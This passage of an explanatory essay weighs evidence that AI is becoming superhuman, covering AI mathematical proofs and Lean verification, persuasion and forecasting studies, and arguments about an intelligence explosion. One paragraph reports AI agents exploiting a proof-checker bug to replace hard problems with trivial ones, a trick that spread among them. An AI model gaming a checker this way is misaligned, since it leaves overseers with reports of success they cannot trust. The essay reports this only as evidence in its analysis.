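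Epoch spent over $220,000 on all its attempts, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems Astra solved. Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems failed. The five solutions alone would give a very different impression of Astra's reliability.

By 29 October, Epoch AI counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved. It counts solutions whether or not AI was involved, but many came in a single large release of proofs by OpenAI.

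These results don't directly compare AI with mathematicians, because Bloom picked only problems that no mathematician had solved. Similarly, if a doctor were tested only on patients whom every other doctor had failed to diagnose, getting 3% of them right would be remarkable, but it wouldn't show whether she was better than her colleagues at diagnosing the rest of their patients.

### Navier–Stokes and the proofs that followed

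The fluid-flow problem that OpenAI said it had solved in September concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use to model air and water. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Clay's official description has four versions of the problem, A to D. Proving A or B would show that the flow stays smooth, and proving C or D would show that it can break down.

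OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove statements C and D of the problem. In its solution, a smooth external force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex then spirals inwards, shrinking and speeding up, until its speed becomes infinite while its energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof at the same time, all running on an unreleased OpenAI model. They found it about 88 hours after the first agents started, and Astra took 17 more hours to write and verify it in Lean.

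The agents had some human guidance. OpenAI's staff chose the problem and assigned versions of it to different groups of agents. When a smaller group solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. The staff also used software to combine the most useful ideas from different groups. OpenAI had started on all the open Millennium Prize Problems, and Navier–Stokes was the only one its agents solved in that effort.

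*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) cites the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's estimate that a customer would have paid around $22 million for the text the agents generated, more than 70,000 times Epoch's budget for one Erdős problem.

The results OpenAI published on 6 October may be better evidence of what one AI can do. The company released 722 manuscripts, sorted into 372 families of results. Nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it got roughly one family of results for every 11 problems.

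One of the manuscripts concerned the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich as writing that for a human "it would be an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". The Fields Medal is one of the highest honours in mathematics.

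Larger claims soon followed. On 26 October, OpenAI said it had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. This is the first half of another Millennium Prize Problem. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. The same day, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published a paper in which a Navier–Stokes flow breaks down without external force.

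| Claim | State of verification in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an external force | Lean proof is public, but differs from the written proof |
| The 722 manuscripts | Many have Lean proofs, but some don't |
| Yang–Mills theory, first half | A committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI has accepted it. The Lean proof is public, but the written proof isn't |
| Riemann hypothesis | The Lean community has certified it |
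| Navier–Stokes without an external force | No outside check yet, and the authors haven't released a numerical certificate that the proof needs |

Nobody has won a prize for any of these. Clay considers a solution only after an approved outlet has published it, at least two years have passed and mathematicians broadly accept it, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize for its Navier–Stokes result.

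### What a Lean check proves

Lean verifies that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. Someone still has to check that this statement matches the actual problem, and the code may not follow the argument in the accompanying paper.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate the difference with a simple example. The expression $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1, because it equals $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. They gave Astra a faulty proof of this that used $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and asked it to write that argument in Lean. Astra instead wrote a correct proof with the right factors, which passed the Lean check even though the proof it was supposed to confirm was wrong.

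They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. In one place, the paper states a stronger estimate than the Lean code proves. In another, the code proves a different bound by a different argument. They say the Lean proof therefore can't confirm that the paper is correct, but they don't claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does contain a genuine solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

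One correct proof is enough to judge whether AI is superhuman. The mismatch matters much more to mathematicians who want to learn from the paper.

The Riemann proof has had the most thorough public check. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of code, and the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had checked the proof. Two tools had confirmed that it proved the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics, which experts had already vetted. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported four days later that nobody outside Alpöge's team had confirmed the statement, but the communities' account contradicts this.

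Alpöge says he doesn't yet fully understand the proof. The physicists who approved the Yang–Mills proof say much the same about its 1,147-page written version. Until recently, mathematicians could be sure of a proof only if somebody had followed its reasoning, so each new proof also gave people a new explanation. Now they can have a proof years before anyone can explain it.

### Is AI superhuman at mathematics?

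The best AI systems are probably now superhuman at proving statements that somebody else has chosen. They have produced hundreds of new results in a few weeks, which no mathematician has ever done, and several of these results concern problems that the best mathematicians in the world had worked on for decades.

But it isn't clear whether AI thinks *better* than mathematicians or just does more thinking. The Yang–Mills proof builds on a programme that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, said in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". An AI that does the work of ten Balabans sounds like Bostrom's collective superintelligence. Witten guesses that the second half of the problem, which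 has no such programme to build on, is "pretty far off".

The Riemann proof was a joint effort. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps. A system that was superhuman at all of mathematics would also have to choose good problems, invent useful concepts and explain its results. Nobody has yet measured AI against the best mathematicians on those skills.

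### A prediction about forecasting and persuasion

Mathematics might be a special case. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that relatively few real-world cognitive tasks would be like chess, where AI far outperforms people. They think that in many other tasks, chance limits how well anyone can do, and people are already close to that limit.

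They made this testable by predicting that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at two tasks, "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)" and "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". By trained humans, they meant particularly teams, and especially teams with "simple automated tools".

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, says the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already been falsified or soon will be. The evidence weakens the reasoning behind those predictions but doesn't yet falsify them as worded.

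### Forecasting

Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score. If a forecaster gives event $i$ the probability $p_i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score over $N$ events is

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that chance limits how good this score can be. Suppose that, given everything anyone could find out, a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election. The best possible forecast is 70%, and over many such elections it averages a score of 0.21. A worse forecaster who says 60% averages 0.22. Telling the two forecasters apart reliably would take more than 300 independent questions, so luck can easily decide a shorter competition.

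An AI has since won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a tournament that runs for a few months on a public forecasting website. It had to beat many experienced human forecasters on questions whose answers weren't yet known. But the prediction is about whether AI can consistently beat trained teams. The tournament covers a broad mix of topics, not just geopolitics, people mostly enter as individuals, and a single win could owe a lot to luck.

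ForecastBench, an ongoing project of the Forecasting Research Institute, comes closer. It compares AI models with the combined forecasts of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments. In October 2025, the superforecasters led with a score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best model (lower is better). The institute extrapolated the trend and estimated that AI would match them around November 2026, with a plausible range of December 2025 to January 2028. Those figures are from long before Astra, so they can't show that people still lead. But even a tie wouldn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted only that AI wouldn't get meaningfully ahead. ForecastBench also includes many questions on topics such as share prices and the weather, so a proper test of their prediction would have to score the geopolitical questions separately.

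### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is much more detailed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated.

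The human persuaders had financial reasons to try hard. The best won prizes of up to £1,000, and many also earned a bonus for each conversation based on how they did relative to the AI. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of research. The canvassers came from a professional fundraising company and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations each.

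| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters received eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards, they made more factual claims but weren't significantly more persuasive. In the experiments with the public and the debaters, the researchers estimated each person's persuasiveness separately, and no one's estimate was above the AI's average.

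The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages as short and as slow as a debater's, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones. This suggests that AI wins mainly by fitting more claims into a conversation rather than by arguing more skilfully.

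Most of the effect also wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

The fourth experiment measured actions by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI or a canvasser. The AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence.

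This does not clearly refute Narayanan and Kapoor. People risk nothing by changing their minds about a policy in a survey, and most people who give a few pence to a children's charity don't think they are acting against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised the same objection to an earlier study, in which AI persuaded people to give up a £20 bonus for charity. A real test would have to involve a serious loss, such as handing over savings to a fraudster, and researchers can't ethically run most experiments of that kind. The debaters also worked alone. If the AI's advantage comes from sheer volume, a team with a searchable file of ready-made paragraphs might match it, and the prediction is about teams of that kind.

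However, the results undermine the argument behind the prediction. If people were already close to the limit of persuasion, an AI couldn't have moved opinions several points further than world champions did. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines are faster than people but say that speed is irrelevant in most areas. In persuasion by text, most of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. The AI is still superhuman at the task, because the person being persuaded responds to the whole conversation and makes no allowance for a human's slower typing.

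Another of their replies, which is harder to test, is that AI is not in any useful sense more intelligent than people acting *with the help of AI*. Yet they accept that in chess, a human with a computer can hardly do better than play whatever move it suggests. Their claim holds there only because the human adds nothing and the pair plays as well as the computer alone. The claim is much stronger where people still contribute something, as Alpöge did when he chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis.

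### Is superintelligence already here?

The economics writer Noah Smith thinks AI is already superhuman. In *Superintelligence is already here, today*, he points out that computers have long been vastly better than people at memory and calculation, but we didn't call that intelligence because it was so narrow. He says AI can now also do most of the kinds of thinking that only people could do before, such as using language, writing software and recognising complex patterns. Smith admits that AI is still worse than people at some things, but he says people are also worse than animals at some things. Chimpanzees beat us at some tests of working memory, and his rabbit hears better than he does, but we still think we are smarter than both.

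He is right that a few losses needn't change the verdict. But the comparison with animals works only if the abilities AI lacks matter as little to our work as a rabbit's hearing, and lasting memory and learning on the job clearly matter more. Although we don't need chimpanzees' help to run a hospital, no AI can yet run one without people.

Smith's claim also depends on a much looser definition than the usual ones, which require superhuman performance in virtually all domains. On Navier–Stokes, OpenAI's agents arguably did what Genewein and colleagues expect of an ASI, since they solved in days a problem that a large community of experts had failed to solve for decades, but that was only one problem.

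Chess, mathematics and persuasion aren't a representative sample of domains, so we can't safely extrapolate from them to everything else. We can show that AI is superhuman only where we can score performance, and AI companies can also use the scores to train their models, so AI tends to improve fastest in the same domains. A mathematician can check a proof with Lean in hours or days, but it takes years to learn whether a head teacher made the right decisions, and even then people will disagree. AI could already be better than people at some things we can't score, but we have no good evidence of it.

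A random sample would be much more informative. Suppose researchers listed several thousand kinds of cognitive work before any testing, drew 59 at random, and found that an AI clearly beat the best people at all 59. If it were ahead in only 95% of the full list, it would have less than a 5% chance of doing that, since $0.95^{59} \approx 0.049$. The result would therefore be good evidence that the AI was ahead in more than 95% of the list. Even a hundred wins in domains that an AI company had picked for itself wouldn't support that conclusion.

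## Would human-level AI soon lead to superhuman AI?

I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to design a better machine, which would design an even better one, and so on, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". But Good's first machine is already superhuman, so his argument doesn't cover the step from an AGI that works about as well as a typical adult to a superhuman one. It also leaves out how large each improvement would be and how long it would take.

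Experts have mostly expected a delay between human-level and superhuman AI. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey in which the median answer was a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI and a 75% chance within thirty.

### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, filled in the missing stage. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

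1. *Equivalence.* There will be AI before long.
2. *Extension.* If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. *Amplification.* If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, though he thinks "within years" would be reasonable too. Each premise allows for exceptions, such as a war that wrecks the economy or a decision not to build the next machine. Someone could accept the whole argument and still not expect superhuman AI by 2031.

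AI++ is also a much higher bar than most definitions of superintelligence, so an ASI could exist even if the amplification premise were false.

Chalmers defends the equivalence premise partly by pointing to evolution, which produced human intelligence without any foresight. Engineers can plan ahead, so they ought to manage it faster. His case for the extension premise depends on engineers using an *extendible* method, one that they can easily improve to get a more intelligent system. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain into software may not be extendible either, since a more accurate copy of an average brain is still an average brain. He thinks machine learning probably is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

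Today's AI comes from machine learning, and companies have kept improving it with more computing power and better algorithms. Anyone who rejects the extension premise has to explain why those improvements would stop just as AI reached the level of an average person. That would be a strange coincidence unless something limited AI to human ability. The most obvious candidate is that AI learns from people.

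### Does learning from people set a limit?

A language model gets most of its general knowledge from *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. A perfect predictor of human writing would write like a human and make the same mistakes. A model trained this way should therefore level off at human ability, however large it gets.

Even with pretraining alone, a model wouldn't be limited to any one person's ability. A model that has learned from millions of authors can combine a chemist's knowledge with a lawyer's. Predicting text can also be harder than writing it. A chemist who writes up an experiment can copy the result from an instrument, but a model that has to predict the number needs to understand the reaction. Training may, however, teach the model only what results usually look like.

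A more reliable way past the limit is to train the model on outcomes that a computer can check. Developers give it a problem, let it make many attempts and have a program mark them. Training then makes the kind of reasoning that succeeded more likely, and the developers move on to harder problems. Nobody needs to have solved the problems beforehand. Suppose a model solves a certain problem only once in 1,000 attempts. If it makes 5,000 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

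$$1 - 0.999^{5000} \approx 0.993$$

After training on its successes, the model might solve such problems one time in ten, and it might now occasionally solve harder ones.

Go provides unusually clear evidence that this works. In May 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games, beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. In October, DeepMind revealed a version that had learned only by playing against itself. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that it won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie. A related program, AlphaZero, did the same in chess. As Genewein and colleagues explain, its neural network suggests promising moves, and a search looks further ahead to find better ones. The network then learns from what the search found, which makes the next search more efficient.

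This method requires that the model sometimes succeed and that its successes can be checked reliably. If a model's chance of success is one in a trillion, it will almost certainly never succeed in training, so it won't learn. A program also can't grade a plan for running a school. Developers can ask people to rate such plans instead, but then the model learns to produce plans that the raters like, and it isn't rewarded for being right when they are wrong.

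AI can also exploit a faulty checker. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick quickly spread among the agents. Some objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the rest.

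Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of that paper, proposes a possible deeper limit, an "abstraction barrier" that would prevent AI from forming new concepts because it can only recombine the ones people have already put into words. The paper's thought experiment is a modern model trained on just as much text, but only on science from before Newton. Such a model seems very unlikely to be able to work out quantum mechanics. But no human scientist of 1650 could have done so either, because the necessary experiments were still centuries away. The example therefore shows that AI would need new data, but not that it would do less with the data than people did.

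Relying on human text therefore seems to be a weak barrier in mathematics, programming and games, where AI can get feedback without asking people. It could be a serious barrier in management, teaching or politics, and nobody has shown AI to be superhuman in those fields.

### How wide is the human range?

Even an extendible method might take decades to get from the ability of an average person to that of the best. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, thinks it would take much less time. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) summarises his reasoning. The gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee is immense, both in neurons and in the amount of evolution it took. The gap between an ordinary person and Einstein is tiny by comparison, because their brains are almost the same. An AI that improved steadily would therefore take a long time to reach human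 level, but would then surpass even the most intelligent people almost at once.

AI Impacts (2020), a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, checked this idea against the history of several tasks.

| Task | Range crossed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner to better than the best human | about 49 years (1957–2006) |
| Draughts | beginner to better than the best human | about 38 years (1956–1994) |
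| Go | beginner to better than the best human | over 30 years (before 1987 to 2017) |
| StarCraft, a video game | beginner to high professional | about 20 years |
| Recognising objects in photographs | untrained human to trained human | 3 years |

AI crossed the human range quickly only in object recognition, where the range was narrower than from beginner to champion. On this evidence, AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* seems right that the human range is substantial. Yudkowsky's comparison of brains doesn't show otherwise, because a small difference in design can make a huge difference in performance, just as changing one character can stop a computer program from running.

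Chess is the best-documented slow case. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the first complete chess program had an Elo rating of around 800 in 1957, roughly that of a human beginner, though this figure comes from a graph with no clear source. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, above any human rating before or since, which makes the average gain about 43 points a year. At that rate, a program would take about 32 years to get from an average player's 1500 to Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Programs kept improving at a similar rate after passing the best humans, with the top rating rising to 3558 over the next 14 years, or about 47 points a year.

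Draughts programs stopped improving because they reached perfect play. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates this to 2007, 13 years after the programs overtook people.

These times are probably a poor guide to how long a modern AI company would need, because only a few small teams worked on game programs for most of those decades. In 2023, GPT-4 fell well short of a well-educated adult in mathematics, as measured by the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. Three years later, AI was proving results that the best living mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. The human range is wide, but an industry with enough money and a good way to check answers can cross it in a few years.

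### The last missing ability

An AI becomes an AGI only when its slowest-developing ability reaches the level of a typical adult, and by then its other abilities may have had years to improve beyond that level. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect the first AGI to already be superhuman at many tasks. An AI that is merely human-level at everything may never exist.

Improving the last ability can also suddenly raise an AI's success rate at whole jobs. Suppose a job has five parts and succeeds only if all of them go well. A human professional gets each part right 90% of the time and so completes 59% of jobs. An AI gets each of four parts right 99% of the time but the fifth only 20% of the time, so it completes just 19%. If its fifth ability improves to the human level of 90%, the AI completes 86%. Its success rate rises from a third of the professional's to almost one and a half times the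 professional's, although the ability that improved only matches the professional's.

But this AI isn't a superintelligence. However good it gets at the other four parts, it can't complete more than 90% of jobs until the fifth improves again. To become one, it would have to raise nearly all its weakest abilities from typical human levels to far beyond those of the best people. Those abilities may be weak because they are hard to train, so progress on them could stay slow.

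Learning on the job, which AI still does poorly, may be an exception. A new doctor learns mainly from her own patients. If an AI doctor could learn as well as she does, a thousand copies could each see different patients and every night pool what they had learned. Genewein and colleagues note that identical systems could share the adjustments that experience makes to their neural networks, as well as records of what happened. If that worked, the AI might remain at the level of a typical human learner for only a very short time.

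### Copies and speed

The owner of an AGI wouldn't have to make it any cleverer to get more work out of it. Anthropic reports running roughly 30,000 AI agents at once, where an agent is an AI model that carries out a task largely by itself. There are 168 hours in a week, and a full-time employee works about 40 of them. If the agents never stop, they work as many hours as

$$30{,}000 \times \frac{168}{40} = 126{,}000$$

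full-time employees.

This overstates what the agents achieve, because it counts hours rather than useful work. Agents wait for programs to finish and for people to answer questions. Several may try the same problem when only one solution is needed, and somebody has to review the results. If the agents are idle half the time and half of what they finish is discarded, they do the work of 31,500 employees rather than 126,000. Even that figure assumes that an hour of an agent's work is worth an hour of a competent person's. The right figure is zero for a task that no agent can do, and could be far above 126,000 for a task that an agent does 50 times as fast as a person.

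Copies of a model also share its weaknesses. A thousand copies of the Go program KataGo would all lose to the same trick. Human organisations benefit from both the number and the variety of their workers, and Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far copies of a single model can gain the benefits of variety.

Their example of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, shows how much AI labour can do in favourable conditions. AI translated Bun's 500,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in under two weeks. A programmer who translated and tested 200 lines a day would need 2,500 working days, or about ten years. The job suits many agents because they can divide the code between them, the old version shows exactly what the new one has to do, and tests can expose mistakes. Deciding what a tool like Bun should do is much harder to split up or check.

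The first AGI might also be too expensive to copy on this scale. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed amount of AI work falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that cost $1 billion when AGI arrived would cost about $250,000 six years later. A very expensive AGI might therefore take years to become a large workforce, while one that was cheap from the start could have thousands of copies running within days.

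Genewein and colleagues argue that millions or billions of human-level AIs, each running far faster than a person, would surely amount to the step from AGI to ASI. Their argument is strong for work that the AIs can divide and check, if they can coordinate. Coordination might even be easier for them than for people, since an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee without layers of managers.

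### Would the improvements keep coming?

None of this requires AI to design better AI, but Chalmers's amplification premise does. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. This says that a designer who becomes 10% more intelligent, for example, also becomes 10% better at designing intelligent machines. If each generation of AI designs a successor $\delta$ times as intelligent as itself, then intelligence after $n$ generations is

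$$I_n = I_0\,\delta^n$$

If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, it takes 49 generations to get a hundredfold increase. But suppose the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Every generation is still better than the last, just as Good said, but the total

$$1.1 \times 1.05 \times 1.025 \times \dots \approx 1.21$$

never gets more than about 21% above the starting point.

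Even the first series could be slow. If each generation took six months, 49 of them would take more than 24 years. Faster designers would shorten the wait. If the first generation takes two years and each successor works twice as fast, the next generations take one year, six months and so on, and infinitely many fit into four years. Physical limits would end this speedup at some point, as Chalmers says, though perhaps not until machines were far faster than people.

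He also shows that the argument doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. It could start from one ability, such as programming, if AI that was better at programming could build AI that was even better at it. This improvement could begin before AGI exists, because an AI might be a superb programmer but a poor project manager. It would lead to superintelligence only if other abilities improved along with programming, or if the AI programmers could build systems that had those abilities.

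Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues against the amplification premise in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but gives five reasons to doubt that it would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

| Objection | Thorstad's example | Which premise it hits |
|---|---|---|
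| Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence | In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months | Amplification, especially "soon after" |
| Good ideas become harder to find | New US drugs per billion dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s | Amplification, because each generation gains less |
| One bottleneck can slow everything | Speeding up nine-tenths of a process makes the whole at most ten times faster | "Soon after", in both extension and amplification |
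| Physical resources and laws impose limits | The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom | Amplification over many generations |
| Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power | Exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in chess and weather forecasting | Extension and amplification, if they rely on more computing |

Thorstad adds that rapid growth often stops. In 1960 a famous model of world population predicted that it would become infinite by 2026.

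Chalmers defended proportionality by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Turing may have been only somewhat better at designing things, but he helped to invent the computer, while the average person invented nothing important. Thorstad answers that one example from the early days of computing, when many easy discoveries were still available, can't show that progress will stay fast. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer. Both replies are convincing and leave the proportionality thesis with little direct support.

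His evidence from chess is weaker. Programs' Elo ratings have risen in a roughly straight line, but every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds. It also took programs far beyond Carlsen.

Genewein and colleagues consider the objection that ideas become harder to find. They and Thorstad both cite a finding that improving computer chips at the historical pace took about 18 times as much research effort by 2014 as in 1971. Training that many more human researchers takes years, but a company could run 18 times as many digital ones within hours by diverting computers from other work, or within weeks by installing more.

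This reply is good, but ideas get harder to find with each discovery, not with each passing year, so faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner. If AI made those 43 years of progress in four, the necessary effort would rise 18-fold in that time, and the digital workforce would have to double about once a year to maintain the pace. That may well be possible for a while, but the digital researchers would also need computers for their experiments. Whether AI research can sustain such growth depends on how much progress each increase in effort brings, which researchers have begun to measure.

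Bottlenecks are the hardest of Thorstad's objections to answer. A new chip factory takes years to build, however clever its designers are. Still, research that goes ten times faster produces a decade's progress in a year. Bottlenecks make an intelligence explosion over a weekend very unlikely, but they don't rule out a move from AGI to ASI within a few years.

Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". He argues mainly against the prospect of AI that is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. A system well ahead of the best people in nearly every field could require a much smaller advance, especially if it started out as an AGI already superhuman at many things.

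### DeepMind's routes and obstacles

Genewein and colleagues set out four routes from AGI to ASI, and developers could follow several at once:

- *Scaling* means more computing power, bigger models and more data.
- *A new paradigm* would replace today's kind of neural network or the way developers train it. The paper considers this almost impossible to forecast.
- *Groups of agents* could together do what no single AGI can, as companies do with people.
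- *Recursive improvement* means AI that helps to produce better AI. It could do this by improving designs, as evolution changes genes, or by producing knowledge and tools for later systems to learn from, as human culture does. It could also free up resources through specialisation. Einstein would have had little time for physics if he had needed to grow his own food.

Scaling and groups of agents are likely to be the quickest routes to superhuman AI, because both could start with the AGI that would already exist. The paper lists seven obstacles and a possible way to overcome each.

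| Obstacle | How it could slow progress | What might overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good human text | Simulations, and AI output that a search or checker has improved |
| Resources | Money, chips or energy can't grow fast enough | Income from AI and greater efficiency |
| Neural networks | Today's approach never reaches AGI | New components or a new paradigm |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort | Large numbers of digital researchers |
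| Abstraction | AI can't form new concepts | Learning directly from the world, or large groups of agents |
| Evaluation | Nobody can measure general ability above human level | Automated tests and open scientific problems |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public anger lead to limits on AI | Competition between companies and countries |

Not all of the obstacles affect the gap between AGI and ASI. If neural networks can't reach AGI, both will come later, but ASI might still follow AGI quickly. A shortage of money or energy, however, could widen the gap. If companies had to spend everything they could raise to build the first AGI, they would have little left to train a bigger model or run a million copies.

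Evaluation may be the most awkward obstacle because it affects every route. Developers improve AI by comparing versions and keeping the better one, so they get stuck if they can't tell which is better. AI could therefore get further ahead of humans in mathematics, where developers can rely on proofs, while abilities that are hard to score stay near human level for much longer.

Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much each obstacle matters. Chalmers thought an intelligence explosion was most likely to fail for lack of motivation, because people, or the machines themselves, might choose not to build the next generation. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government wouldn't try to prevent an explosion, because that would only make it more likely that another country got there first.

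## How fast is AI improving, and can it speed itself up?

Kevin Kelly thinks people confuse what goes into AI with what comes out. In a memo on The Technium, he wrote that "the only exponential in AI is in its input", because companies need exponentially more data and computing power for each modest improvement in reasoning. He concluded that we have time. If he is right, even a short step from human-level to superhuman AI would be slow and expensive.

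The inputs to AI development have grown exponentially. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year and that spending on computing grows about 2.5-fold. Better algorithms also cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year, which has the same effect as tripling the number of chips. Multiplying these three factors gives about 11, which they round down to tenfold growth a year in "effective compute". They think this could produce linear or exponential gains in ability, or anything in between.

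Whether AI's abilities have grown exponentially too depends on how you measure them.

### Time horizons

The best-known exponential trend in AI progress is the growth in models' time horizons, measured by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It isn't how long the model can work alone, and AI agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

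METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI model then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ describes how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when $t = h$, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. A model with a 16-hour horizon and $\beta = 1$ will complete 94% of one-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is four hours.

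| Model | METR published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | about 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. At that faster rate, the horizon would grow eightfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the earlier rate.

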